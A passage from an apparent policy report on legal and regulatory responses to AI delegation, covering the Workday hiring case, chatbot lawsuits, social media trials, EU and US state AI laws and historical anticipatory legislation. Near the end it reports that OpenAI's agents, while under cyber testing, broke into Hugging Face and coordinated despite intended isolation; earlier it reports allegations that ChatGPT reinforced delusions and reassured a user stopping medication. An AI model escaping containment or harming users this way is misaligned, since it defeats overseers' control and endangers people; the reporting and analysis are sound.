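| Discovery, when each side must hand over documents | A case strong enough to get this far | System records could reveal that staff approved drafts in ten seconds |
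| Verdict and remedy | A finding in the claimant's favour | The claimant receives the missing money, and the staffing stays the same |

The US Supreme Court applied the standing requirement strictly in a 2021 case against the credit agency TransUnion, which had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other companies. The other 6,332 had a serious error on file, but it had not yet affected them. An office that has lost the ability to spot errors, but has not yet made a harmful one, is in a similar position.

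Claims over a diffuse harm can fail because no individual can prove causation, even when the statistics are clear. In the earlier example, skilled staff let 100 wrong decisions through in every 10,000. If their skills decline moderately and the number rises to 180, the decline has harmed 80 people, but nobody can tell which 80. For any one of the 180, the chance that a skilled caseworker would have caught the error is 80 in 180, or 44%. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that the decline more likely than not caused their harm, so all 180 claims could fail.

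Those claimants could still appeal and recover their benefits, because the decisions were wrong whatever the cause. A court can therefore correct each error without considering why the office makes so many.

### Workday and automated hiring

*Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched case about delegating hiring decisions to AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying he had applied for between 80 and 100 jobs through its system and been rejected each time. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* summarises the history. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but ruled that the law could treat Workday as an employer in the case. The ruling matters for other suppliers of decision tools, which usually argue that their customers make the decisions.

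The remaining claims rest on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful regardless of intent. In June 2026 Lin let most of them continue, including claims under California law by people who lived and applied for jobs outside California. The applicants had argued that the scoring happened in California, where Workday runs its software, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris.

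Lin has not yet decided whether the applicants can sue as a group on those claims. This matters because discrimination by software may be visible only in large numbers. Suppose a tool passes 10% of younger applicants and 6% of older ones. An employer with 20 applicants from each group would, on average, pass two younger people and about one older person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 500 such employers, the tool would pass 1,000 of 10,000 younger applicants and 600 of 10,000 older ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

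The applicants say that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers. Workday replied on 10 November 2026 that two different companies had built the three features in dispute and that each customer chose whether and how to use them. The disagreement is about whether Workday's tools resemble Robodebt, where one flaw undermined every debt, or Horizon, where each branch's case was different.

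Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two more of Workday's arguments. More than 15,000 people have joined a separate group claim about age, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them. It also says the applicants' expert could not analyse age because the discovery data did not include it. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If Workday is right, thousands of people may be unable to find out whether a machine assessed them, which would show how little trace AI delegation leaves.

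Workday's comparison of employers is less persuasive. Workday says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications fail anyway, so these reports cannot show whether the feature changed anyone's chances. A better test would compare pass rates for older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers, but that requires the missing age data.

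### Chatbots and individual harm

People who sue over chatbots often have the evidence that Workday's applicants lack, because the conversations are recorded. In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT, reinforced users' delusions or encouraged them to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits that October.

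One recent suit is about delegation. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication and reassured her when she reported worrying symptoms. She died in February 2026. *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports their argument that the chatbot took the place of medical judgement. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and her parents will still have to prove that ChatGPT's advice caused it. OpenAI says ChatGPT should not replace professional care.

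OpenAI disputes causation in other cases too. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, and the company blamed his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The misuse defence would be much weaker for workplace software, because a caseworker who approves an AI draft is using the system as its supplier intended.

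These suits could make chatbots safer, but they involve deaths and breakdowns, where the injury is obvious. Someone who gradually stops making their own decisions because a chatbot makes adequate ones has no comparable injury to sue over.

### What the social media trials achieved

Lawsuits over social media addiction have gone furthest in turning a diffuse harm into legal claims. The plaintiffs challenge features that every user encounters, such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds, rather than particular posts. The Straits Times' *Social media giants on trial for addicting children* (2026) reported more than 3,000 claims by young users and their families and more than 1,300 by school districts.

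Courts handled the volume of lawsuits by trying a few test cases first. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

State governments had an easier route, because they could sue on behalf of the public without proving that an app had harmed each child. In New Mexico, a jury set civil penalties of $375 million against Meta. A judge then added $567 million in August, treating the company as a "public nuisance" comparable to air pollution. A public nuisance interferes with something the whole community is entitled to, so the concept suits harms spread across many people. If the order survives Meta's planned appeal, $420 million of the second sum will pay for services such as treatment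 and prevention, according to Complex's *Meta Pushes Back After $567 Million Child Mental Health Harm Ruling*.

The largest case began in 2021, when former Meta employee Frances Haugen leaked the company's internal research and a group of states opened an investigation. The case went to trial in August 2026, and days later Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to 48 states and several territories. The payments would average at most $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta also agreed to change its apps for teenagers, including a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift and a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m.

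Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, thinks the agreement lets Meta define harm. But he praised the section on checking users' ages because it contains targets and independent tests. "Meta should be measured on effectiveness, not effort," he told Boston 25 News in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*. The planted-error test would apply the same principle to the housing office.

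Settlements also kept much of the evidence out of public view. Meta and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled a second Los Angeles case around the start of November, shortly before opening statements. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to testify. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that settling early protects executives from questioning and keeps internal documents private. Victims get money sooner, but other advocates lose some material that might have persuaded a legislature.

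AI delegation lacks some of the features that made these cases work. One company designed each app and documented the harm in its own research. At the housing office, responsibility is divided, and probably nobody wrote a memo about the result. A state attorney general would also be less eager to sue the state's own housing office than a technology company.

### The new European product liability rules

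A 2024 European Union directive will soon make some claimants' task easier. It holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive also deals with the evidence problem that defeated so many postmasters. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A European family in the position of Wan's parents would not have to reconstruct how a model works to win.

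However, claimants can recover only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Purely financial losses and discrimination do not qualify, which rules out claims like the underpaid housing claimant's and Mobley's. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people prove other AI harms, but announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal because governments could not agree.

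### How regulators already reach AI delegation

Older laws on consumer protection, privacy and employment rarely depend on which technology a company uses, so regulators can often apply them to AI without new legislation. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The commission objected partly because Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy or trained its staff properly, much like the problem at the housing office.

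European privacy law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder for organisations to avoid this restriction by having someone sign each decision. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, it ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the result. The same reasoning could apply to a housing office that accepts nearly every AI draft, though national law may authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards.

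In 2020, California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency and told it to write rules on automated decisions. The agency approved them in July 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. The rules cover companies that use automated technology for significant decisions, including those on jobs, lending, housing, education and health care. Companies already doing so have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people beforehand that they use the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, such as when a person can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result.

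The rules apply only where technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, so the definition of human involvement does most of the work. A human reviewer counts only if that person:

- knows how to interpret the system's output,
- analyses it together with any other relevant information, and
- has authority to change the decision.

The caseworkers who approve every draft would meet at most the last condition. A company with competent reviewers falls outside these rules, which gives it a reason to keep those reviewers. This is close to structural reform, because the law now distinguishes people who make decisions from people who only sign them.

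The rules have large gaps, however. The agency's law covers businesses but not public bodies, so the rules could apply to a private landlord's software but not to a government housing office's. Companies mostly judge for themselves whether their reviewers qualify. An inspector could test whether reviewers catch planted errors, but the rules do not require it.

The agency also narrowed its proposal before adopting it. Earlier drafts covered technology that substantially helped a person decide, but businesses complained about the cost and Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to limit the rules. The final version exempts a company whose staff properly examine each AI recommendation, even if they almost always follow it. That is reasonable while the staff can judge the recommendations, but they could lose that ability without anyone noticing.

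California's Civil Rights Council chose a broader definition. Since October 2025, its employment rules have covered systems that make a decision or help a person make one. Employers must keep the resulting data for four years, which could help applicants who face the evidence problem in the Workday case. The two California regulators define AI delegation differently, so an advocate could reasonably take a hiring tool to the Council and a lending tool to the other regulator.

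### How a technical standard becomes binding

Technical standards are voluntary, but companies often have little choice about following them. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, including those that help decide who receives public benefits. The European Commission has asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these requirements into detailed specifications. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has formally recognised, regulators must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard must show compliance another way, which is usually slower and riskier.

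Standards can also gain force without such a law. Governments and large firms write them into contracts, and courts may treat them as evidence of reasonable care. Texas adopted an AI law in 2025 that gives companies a defence if they substantially follow the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The European text on human oversight is the most important one for the housing office. Under the AI Act, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A committee could interpret effective oversight as a review screen, a manual and a training certificate. It could instead require suppliers to include a planted-error test and report what share of errors a typical reviewer catches. Few people outside the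 committee would notice the choice, but it would affect offices in 27 countries. Even the stronger version would mainly bind suppliers and would not cover the office's staffing.

The Commission originally wanted the committee's standards by April 2025, but the first draft did not reach public consultation until that October. Companies then argued that they could not comply with requirements nobody had specified, and EU lawmakers postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which had been due to begin in August 2026. Slow work by a standards body can therefore delay a law that a parliament has already passed.

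In the United States, NIST's AI centre launched an initiative in February 2026 to develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision. Another part of NIST asked for advice on how to identify an agent and record what it has permission to do. If every agent carried an identity and a record of who had authorised it, researchers could begin to count how much money AI systems spend without supervision, one of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. However, NIST's work is mainly about security and compatibility, and identifying an agent does not ensure that anyone can check its work.

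Anyone can in theory influence a standard, but the committees meet for years and companies can pay employees to attend. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten from civil society. A high company share is not improper by itself, because the committee needs the knowledge of engineers who build the systems. But suppliers would be deciding whether to require a planted-error test that they would have to pay for. The EU funds consumer and trade union organisations to take part, although national standards bodies cast the formal votes.

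Outsiders also have trouble following the documents. Standards organisations usually sell them, and for years people had to buy standards that helped define their legal rights. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required the release of some recognised toy safety standards because they form part of EU law. Advocates can now make a stronger case for free access to the AI standards, but only after the committee has finished them.

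### Reversal and federal pressure on the states

A decision that attracts little attention is easier to obtain but has fewer defenders. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, the theory behind the Workday case, but Duane Morris describes private plaintiffs pressing ahead with it. Advocates therefore have good reason not to depend on a single institution.

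State AI laws face a more direct challenge. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to fight them in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so either the task force has to persuade judges or Congress has to pass a law that overrides the states, known as pre-emption. Congress had declined to do so in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

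Frazier (2025) argues for federal control of AI policy in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*. He says that by doing nothing, Congress effectively leaves AI policy to California and subjects 300 million other Americans to laws they never voted for. The June 2026 ruling in the Workday case gives his complaint some support, because it allowed California employment law to cover applicants and jobs in other states.

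The argument is strongest for rules about how companies train large models, which are hard to vary by state, and weaker for rules about how landlords or employers use AI systems to make decisions about local people. Frazier also wants Congress to promote the adoption of AI and give companies room to experiment. A federal law that did this would increase delegation, and if it also overrode the California rules, there might be no replacement for their definition of a competent human reviewer.

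### Preparing the main agenda

Moving an issue to a different venue can sometimes settle it. The DDT ban survived even though Congress never passed a law specifically against DDT, but the EPA could enforce it by controlling a few manufacturers. Keeping people skilled in thousands of offices, by contrast, takes money, which courts and standards committees cannot provide.

The social media settlement has the same limit, even with a single powerful defendant. It binds Meta but not its competitors, and $5 billion of the payment depends on states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said in Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* that only Congress could make the protections permanent and apply them to every platform.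 Meta has urged its rivals to adopt similar measures. Like the refiners that had already paid for unleaded petrol, it might now support a law that imposed the same costs on its competitors.

Courts and regulators seem most useful for producing what a legislature can later use, such as a working definition, a set of internal documents or proof that companies can afford to comply with a rule. They can also hinder reform, because compensation can reduce the pressure for it.

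The order of steps therefore matters, as *Timing and Sequence in Agenda Setting and Policy Change*, a comparative study of lawn-care policy, suggests more generally. For AI delegation, a duty to tell people about automated decisions probably needs to come before the lawsuits. California will require these notices for existing systems from January 2027, about two months before the Workday hearing. That is too late for people who have already joined the case, and employers whose recruiters genuinely review each application will not have to send them. But a future applicant who receives a notice will at least know that a machine made the decision, which Workday says most of the 15,000 cannot show.

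## Technology laws passed before widespread harm

A legislature can pass a law before the harm it addresses is widespread, whereas a court has to wait until someone is injured. The United States passed such a law on genetic discrimination in 2008, and Britain passed one on embryo research in 1990. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the largest such attempt for AI. The EU has since postponed part of it, and Colorado replaced its own AI law before it took effect.

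### How a projected harm gets attention

Most problems reach officials because people are already suffering. Rob DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* examines what he calls anticipatory problems, which experts project for the future and people worry about now because they could be catastrophic. DeLeo studied how the US government handled nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), pandemic influenza and global warming.

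DeLeo thinks indicators can partly replace disasters in drawing policymakers' attention to a problem. He explains in Murphy's *Getting Ready for Disaster* that focusing events come too late to prevent the first harm, and that feedback requires an existing programme to evaluate. An indicator can show where a trend is heading. Counts of bird flu cases let experts project a pandemic, and in November 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for one. By then, bird flu had killed fewer than 100 people worldwide and nobody in the United States.

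Officials still have to accept that a number is a sign of something worse. In *Data Matters…Sometimes*, DeLeo adds that interest groups compete over which statistic officials adopt. At the housing benefit office, the software supplier would propose processing times, and a claimants' group would want the share of errors that staff catch.

*Nanolessons for Revamping Government Oversight of Technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, acknowledged that nobody had documented any harm specifically caused by a nanomaterial. It still proposed a new federal agency, with about 43,500 staff and an $18 billion annual budget, to oversee nanotechnology and other technologies. Congress never created the agency, although it had passed a law in 2003 that funded nanotechnology research, including research into the risks. Global warming had decades of indicators, but a bill to cap emissions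 passed the House by only 219 to 212 in 2009 and died in the Senate. In these cases, Congress was more willing to pay for research and preparation than to restrict an industry.

Preparation is also hard to defend because its success is invisible. DeLeo points out that nobody could test the plans for bird flu, since the pandemic they were written for never came. In the earlier housing office example, the assumed chance of a breakdown that trained staff could contain was 10% each year. The chance of five years without a breakdown is then 59% (0.9⁵), so after five years a manager who paid for those staff would more often than not have no contained breakdown to point to as evidence that the money was well spent.

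### Genetic discrimination

An employer or health insurer could use a genetic test to turn away a healthy person who might later become ill. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced the first bill against this in 1995, and Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in 2008.

The bill's supporters could point to only a handful of cases. In the best known, a railway company secretly ran genetic tests on workers who had reported wrist injuries, and in 2002 paid $2.2 million to settle the resulting claims. Business groups opposed the bill, arguing that the problem hardly existed and that other laws already dealt with it.

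Supporters also argued that people were refusing genetic tests because they feared discrimination, a harm that did not depend on how many had actually been discriminated against. In studies at the National Institutes of Health, nearly a third of those offered a test for breast cancer risk declined it, citing worries about health insurance. Whether or not insurers would have dropped them, they went without information that could have helped them, and researchers lost volunteers. This harm was already happening, and Congress could count it. The argument also won the bill powerful allies, including Francis Collins, who ran the government's human genome research.

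The bill then stalled in Congress for years despite having almost no open opponents there. The Senate passed versions of it unanimously in 2003 and 2005, but House leaders did not bring it to a vote. After Democrats won control of the House in 2006, the final bill passed 95–0 in the Senate and 414–1 in the House.

Concessions to business helped GINA pass. The law does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, or employers with fewer than 15 staff. It also rules out disparate impact claims, the kind of claim that applicants suing Workday rely on.

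### Embryo research

In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The birth was sudden and rare, and everybody learned of it at once, but it harmed nobody. It showed that human embryos could now be kept in a laboratory, and no law governed what scientists could do to them.

The British government appointed a committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended creating an authority to license clinics and laboratories, and making it a crime to do research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that age, an embryo develops the first trace of a body axis and can no longer split into twins. The limit was a compromise between people who objected to all embryo research and scientists who wanted to continue it. Inspectors could check it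 by counting days.

In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 to advance a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients then formed a campaign group called Progress, and two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that followed Warnock's approach. By the time the government introduced its own bill, officials could see that licensing worked. Ministers gave MPs a free vote between a ban and the 14-day limit, and in April 1990 MPs chose the limit by 364 to 193. Days earlier, a London team had reported the first pregnancies from embryos screened for inherited disease.

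The years between the Warnock report and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 changed the outcome, because an immediate law would probably have banned embryo research. Parliament acted much faster on surrogacy. In January 1985 the press reported that Kim Cotton had been paid to carry a baby for another couple, and by July Parliament had banned commercial surrogacy agencies.

### The EU AI Act

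Ursula von der Leyen promised a law on AI before she became president of the European Commission in 2019. The Commission proposed one on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The proposal regulated AI based on how people used it. Systems for hiring or for deciding welfare benefits counted as high-risk and faced strict requirements, while chatbots mostly had to tell users that they were machines.

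OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, six days before national governments agreed their position on the proposal. The release exposed a gap, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard research centre, because the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses at once. Parliament was still working on its version, so members could add them. In March 2023 the two members leading the work suggested treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). A conservative member, Axel Voss, objected that this would cover many harmless activities.

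Governments were divided too. Innovation Origins' *Battle over AI regulation in EU* reports that France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate their own most advanced models through a code of conduct. In December 2023, negotiators settled on a parallel set of rules for general-purpose AI, with heavier duties only for the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against lobbying, blames the European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, along with the largest technology companies, for weakening the deal. It reports that the whole technology sector's lobbying budget rose from €97 million to €113 million in two years, but this does not show what the money achieved on this law. Still, the rules ended up closer to what the companies wanted than to Parliament's first proposal.

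ChatGPT influenced the law's content more than whether it was passed. An incoming president had already put the subject on the agenda.

| | GINA | Embryology Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What made people take the harm seriously | People refusing tests | A successful birth, then an official report | Lists of risky uses, then ChatGPT |
| What opened the window | A change of party control in the House | A government bill with a free vote | A new Commission president's promise |
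| Who pushed | Patient groups, genetic researchers, Slaughter | Warnock, scientists, IVF patients | The Commission, Parliament's negotiators, campaign groups |
| Compromise | Some insurers, small employers and disparate impact left out | Research allowed for 14 days | Lighter rules for most general-purpose models |
| Time taken | 13 years from the first bill | 6 years from the report | 3 years from the proposal |

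GINA and the embryology Act had support from people who wanted the technology to succeed. Geneticists needed patients willing to take tests, and embryologists preferred licensing to the threat of a ban. The closest equivalent for AI delegation might be a software supplier that loses public contracts because officials fear another Robodebt. The supplier could gain from a rule requiring offices to keep staff who can check its system, because the rule would reassure buyers and the supplier wouldn't have to pay for the staff.

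These three laws all passed, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. The American climate bill failed even though it had better indicators than any of them.

### What happened before the rules applied

The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems were not due to begin for two years. In that time the Commission came under pressure to make Europe more competitive, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. On 16 June 2026 Parliament approved a set of amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and the Left accused the EU of giving in to blackmail, while several groups on the other side wanted deeper cuts.

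Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act's duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and education, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. It gives August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. The original Act had already allowed that date for public systems on the market before the duties began, so a housing office that buys its software early could have several years to comply.

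The amendments also weakened the part of the Act most relevant to the loss of human skills. Since February 2025, the Act had required organisations using AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Under the new wording, the Commission and national governments support and facilitate staff training instead. Cooley thinks the obligation remains but that organisations will have to prove less.

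The same amendments banned AI tools that make child sexual abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and applies from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendments took effect. Lawmakers acted quickly against a harm with identifiable victims and a named product, but gave the makers of benefits software another 16 months.

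Colorado went further in 2024, when it became the first US state to pass a broad AI law, which required organisations to take steps against discrimination by systems that make important decisions. Almost immediately after signing it, Governor Jared Polis joined the attorney general and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, in a letter promising to revise it, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Technology firms and investors had objected that it would hold back innovation. Two attempts at a compromise failed in 2025, and legislators postponed the law's start to June 2026.

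Then xAI and the Trump administration challenged the law in court. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Within weeks, legislators replaced the law by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The lawsuit may have determined the timing, but the new text came from a working group of technology, business, labour and legal representatives that Polis had already formed. Rodriguez told CBS News that he may have been "a little bit ahead" of his time.

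The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement remains suspended. It drops most of the duties to look for discrimination in advance. According to The National Law Review's guide, *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), people must be told beforehand that an automated system will be involved in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they must get an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a review by a trained person with authority to overrule the system.

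Colorado's new law would probably apply to a housing office there, because it covers essential government services, which California's privacy rules leave out. The law gives claimants a right to a review, but after ten years of retirements the office would have nobody able to carry it out. That right could force the office to keep some skilled caseworkers, even though the law contains no staffing rule. But claimants have to request the review, and can do so only after a denial, a cut or a similar setback, so someone underpaid by £15 a week from the start would probably not get one.

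Opponents got lawmakers to reconsider Colorado's 2024 AI law and the EU's duties for high-risk AI before either had helped anyone. Older laws had defenders by the time they came under threat. When the British government proposed in 2010 to abolish the authority that licenses fertility clinics, doctors and patient groups objected, and ministers dropped the plan in 2013. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act survived a 2017 bill that would have let employers penalise workers for withholding genetic information from wellness programmes. A long gap between adoption and enforcement gives companies time to comply, but also time to argue for a weaker law before anyone depends on it.

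Notice requirements can be fragile as well. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) compared successive instructions to US federal agencies. Since 2020, agencies have had to keep an inventory of the AI they use. A 2024 memorandum also required them to notify the people affected and let them opt out, but its 2025 replacement removed both requirements. Gaikwad and colleagues found a similar imbalance in North Carolina, where rules are in force to keep the state informed about its own AI systems, but people affected by those systems still have no AI-specific right to challenge them.

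### Frontier models and firing by AI

Several states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California's 2025 law requires developers of these models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws are also anticipatory, but they address catastrophic harm from a few powerful systems. The staff of a housing office could lose all their skills by relying on a less capable model that neither law covers.

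California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, restricts how employers delegate decisions to automated systems. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. According to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the employer must set the result aside if the reviewer can't corroborate it. Employers must also tell workers that a system was involved and whom to contact about it.

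The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* explains, for example, that an employer could not discipline an employee because software flagged her for chronic absence if her personnel file shows that she was on protected leave. A reviewer has to look at the file, so approving a list of names would not be enough.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, writing that it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" even on harmless tools (quoted in Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He agreed that employers could misuse the technology, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said he would return with a version that met the objections.

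| | Vetoed in 2025 | Signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all, including hiring, promotion and job assignments | Firing and discipline |
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice | Before the employer uses the system, in most cases | After a decision that relied primarily on it |

California's unions made the new bill part of a coordinated campaign on AI and jobs. They had a text ready, and the bill's main opponent had already listed what he would accept. Politics also helped. Newsom, a possible presidential candidate, signed the bill a day after President Trump and six technology companies reached a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. He presented California as filling a gap that Washington had left.

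Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* suggests that complaints from Meta employees also prompted the law. They said that AI tools used for layoffs had disproportionately selected people who took medical leave. Those complaints may have helped at the end, but they can't explain why both houses had passed a stronger version in 2025. The law responded more to a common practice than to one scandal. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one tool that automated some part of management.

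This is structural reform on a small scale, because it limits what an employer may delegate and requires a person to answer for the result. But an employer can avoid the duty to corroborate by claiming that the software was only one of several influences. The law also covers public employers, so if the housing office's AI system flagged a caseworker as too slow, someone would have to check the evidence before disciplining her. The Act gives no similar protection to a claimant when the same system stops their rent money.

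A companion law could be a more useful source of indicators. From January 2027, when automation causes a mass layoff in California, the employer's legal notice must identify the jobs lost, the tasks automated and the type of technology, and the state will publish summaries. In October 2026, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose AI's role in such notices, according to Mills. Employers have reason to attribute layoffs to other causes, so the figures will probably be too low, but they should show a trend if employers evade the rule at a steady rate.

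### Whether early laws aim at the wrong harm

Lawmakers who act before a harm is widespread have to guess what it will look like. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act at the Commission, thinks the launch of ChatGPT made them guess badly. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports his view that the launch created great time pressure and encouraged apocalyptic scenarios, so lawmakers added a hurried section on general-purpose models when they could have started a separate process. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2023) objected at the time that adding new provisions in the final negotiations left no room for evidence or public participation.

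Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* gives the reply of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The institute had told the European Commission in August 2021 that the proposed Act did not address general-purpose AI. In its view, ChatGPT only made a known gap impossible to ignore, and the legislative process worked because legislators could still fix it. The institute lobbied for these rules, so it has reason to defend them, but its warning came 15 months before ChatGPT's release, which supports its claim that the gap was already known.

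Later events complicate Mazzini's argument. The hurried section has applied since August 2025, as planned, but lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which officials had prepared for years and which would cover the housing office. Officials had correctly identified a slow harm and drafted the rules carefully, but the duties still did not take effect on time.

With GINA, Congress misjudged the coming problem in a different way. The first case under the law to reach a jury, in 2015, was not about predicting disease. A Georgia warehouse had taken cheek swabs from two workers to find out who was leaving faeces on the premises. The law still applied because Congress had restricted employers' requests for genetic information whatever the purpose.

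The embryology Act came closer to failing. It defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Scientists first cloned an adult mammal in 1996, and in November 2001 a judge ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within three weeks, and in 2003 the House of Lords ruled that the original Act had covered cloned embryos after all.

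Colorado's legislators avoided a similar problem by leaving the term "artificial intelligence" out of their new law, which applies to any technology that processes personal data and produces outputs used in decisions about people. A staffing rule for the housing office could likewise require caseworkers to catch a set share of planted errors, a requirement that would apply to whatever system the office bought. A rule that named a type of model could lapse at the next software upgrade.

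## What the AI incidents and warnings of 2026 put on the agenda

Between July and early December 2026, American politics met most of Kingdon's conditions for a policy window. AI agents attacked a company, and a researcher and several chief executives gave public warnings. An election also changed which party controlled Congress. Legislators responded mainly with proposals about hacking and control of the most powerful models. They paid less attention to jobs, and very little to whether people can still check or replace the systems they rely on.

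### The sequence of events

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI and outside researchers published reports on the attack in late August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

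The dates below come mainly from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and others publish their reports on the attack |
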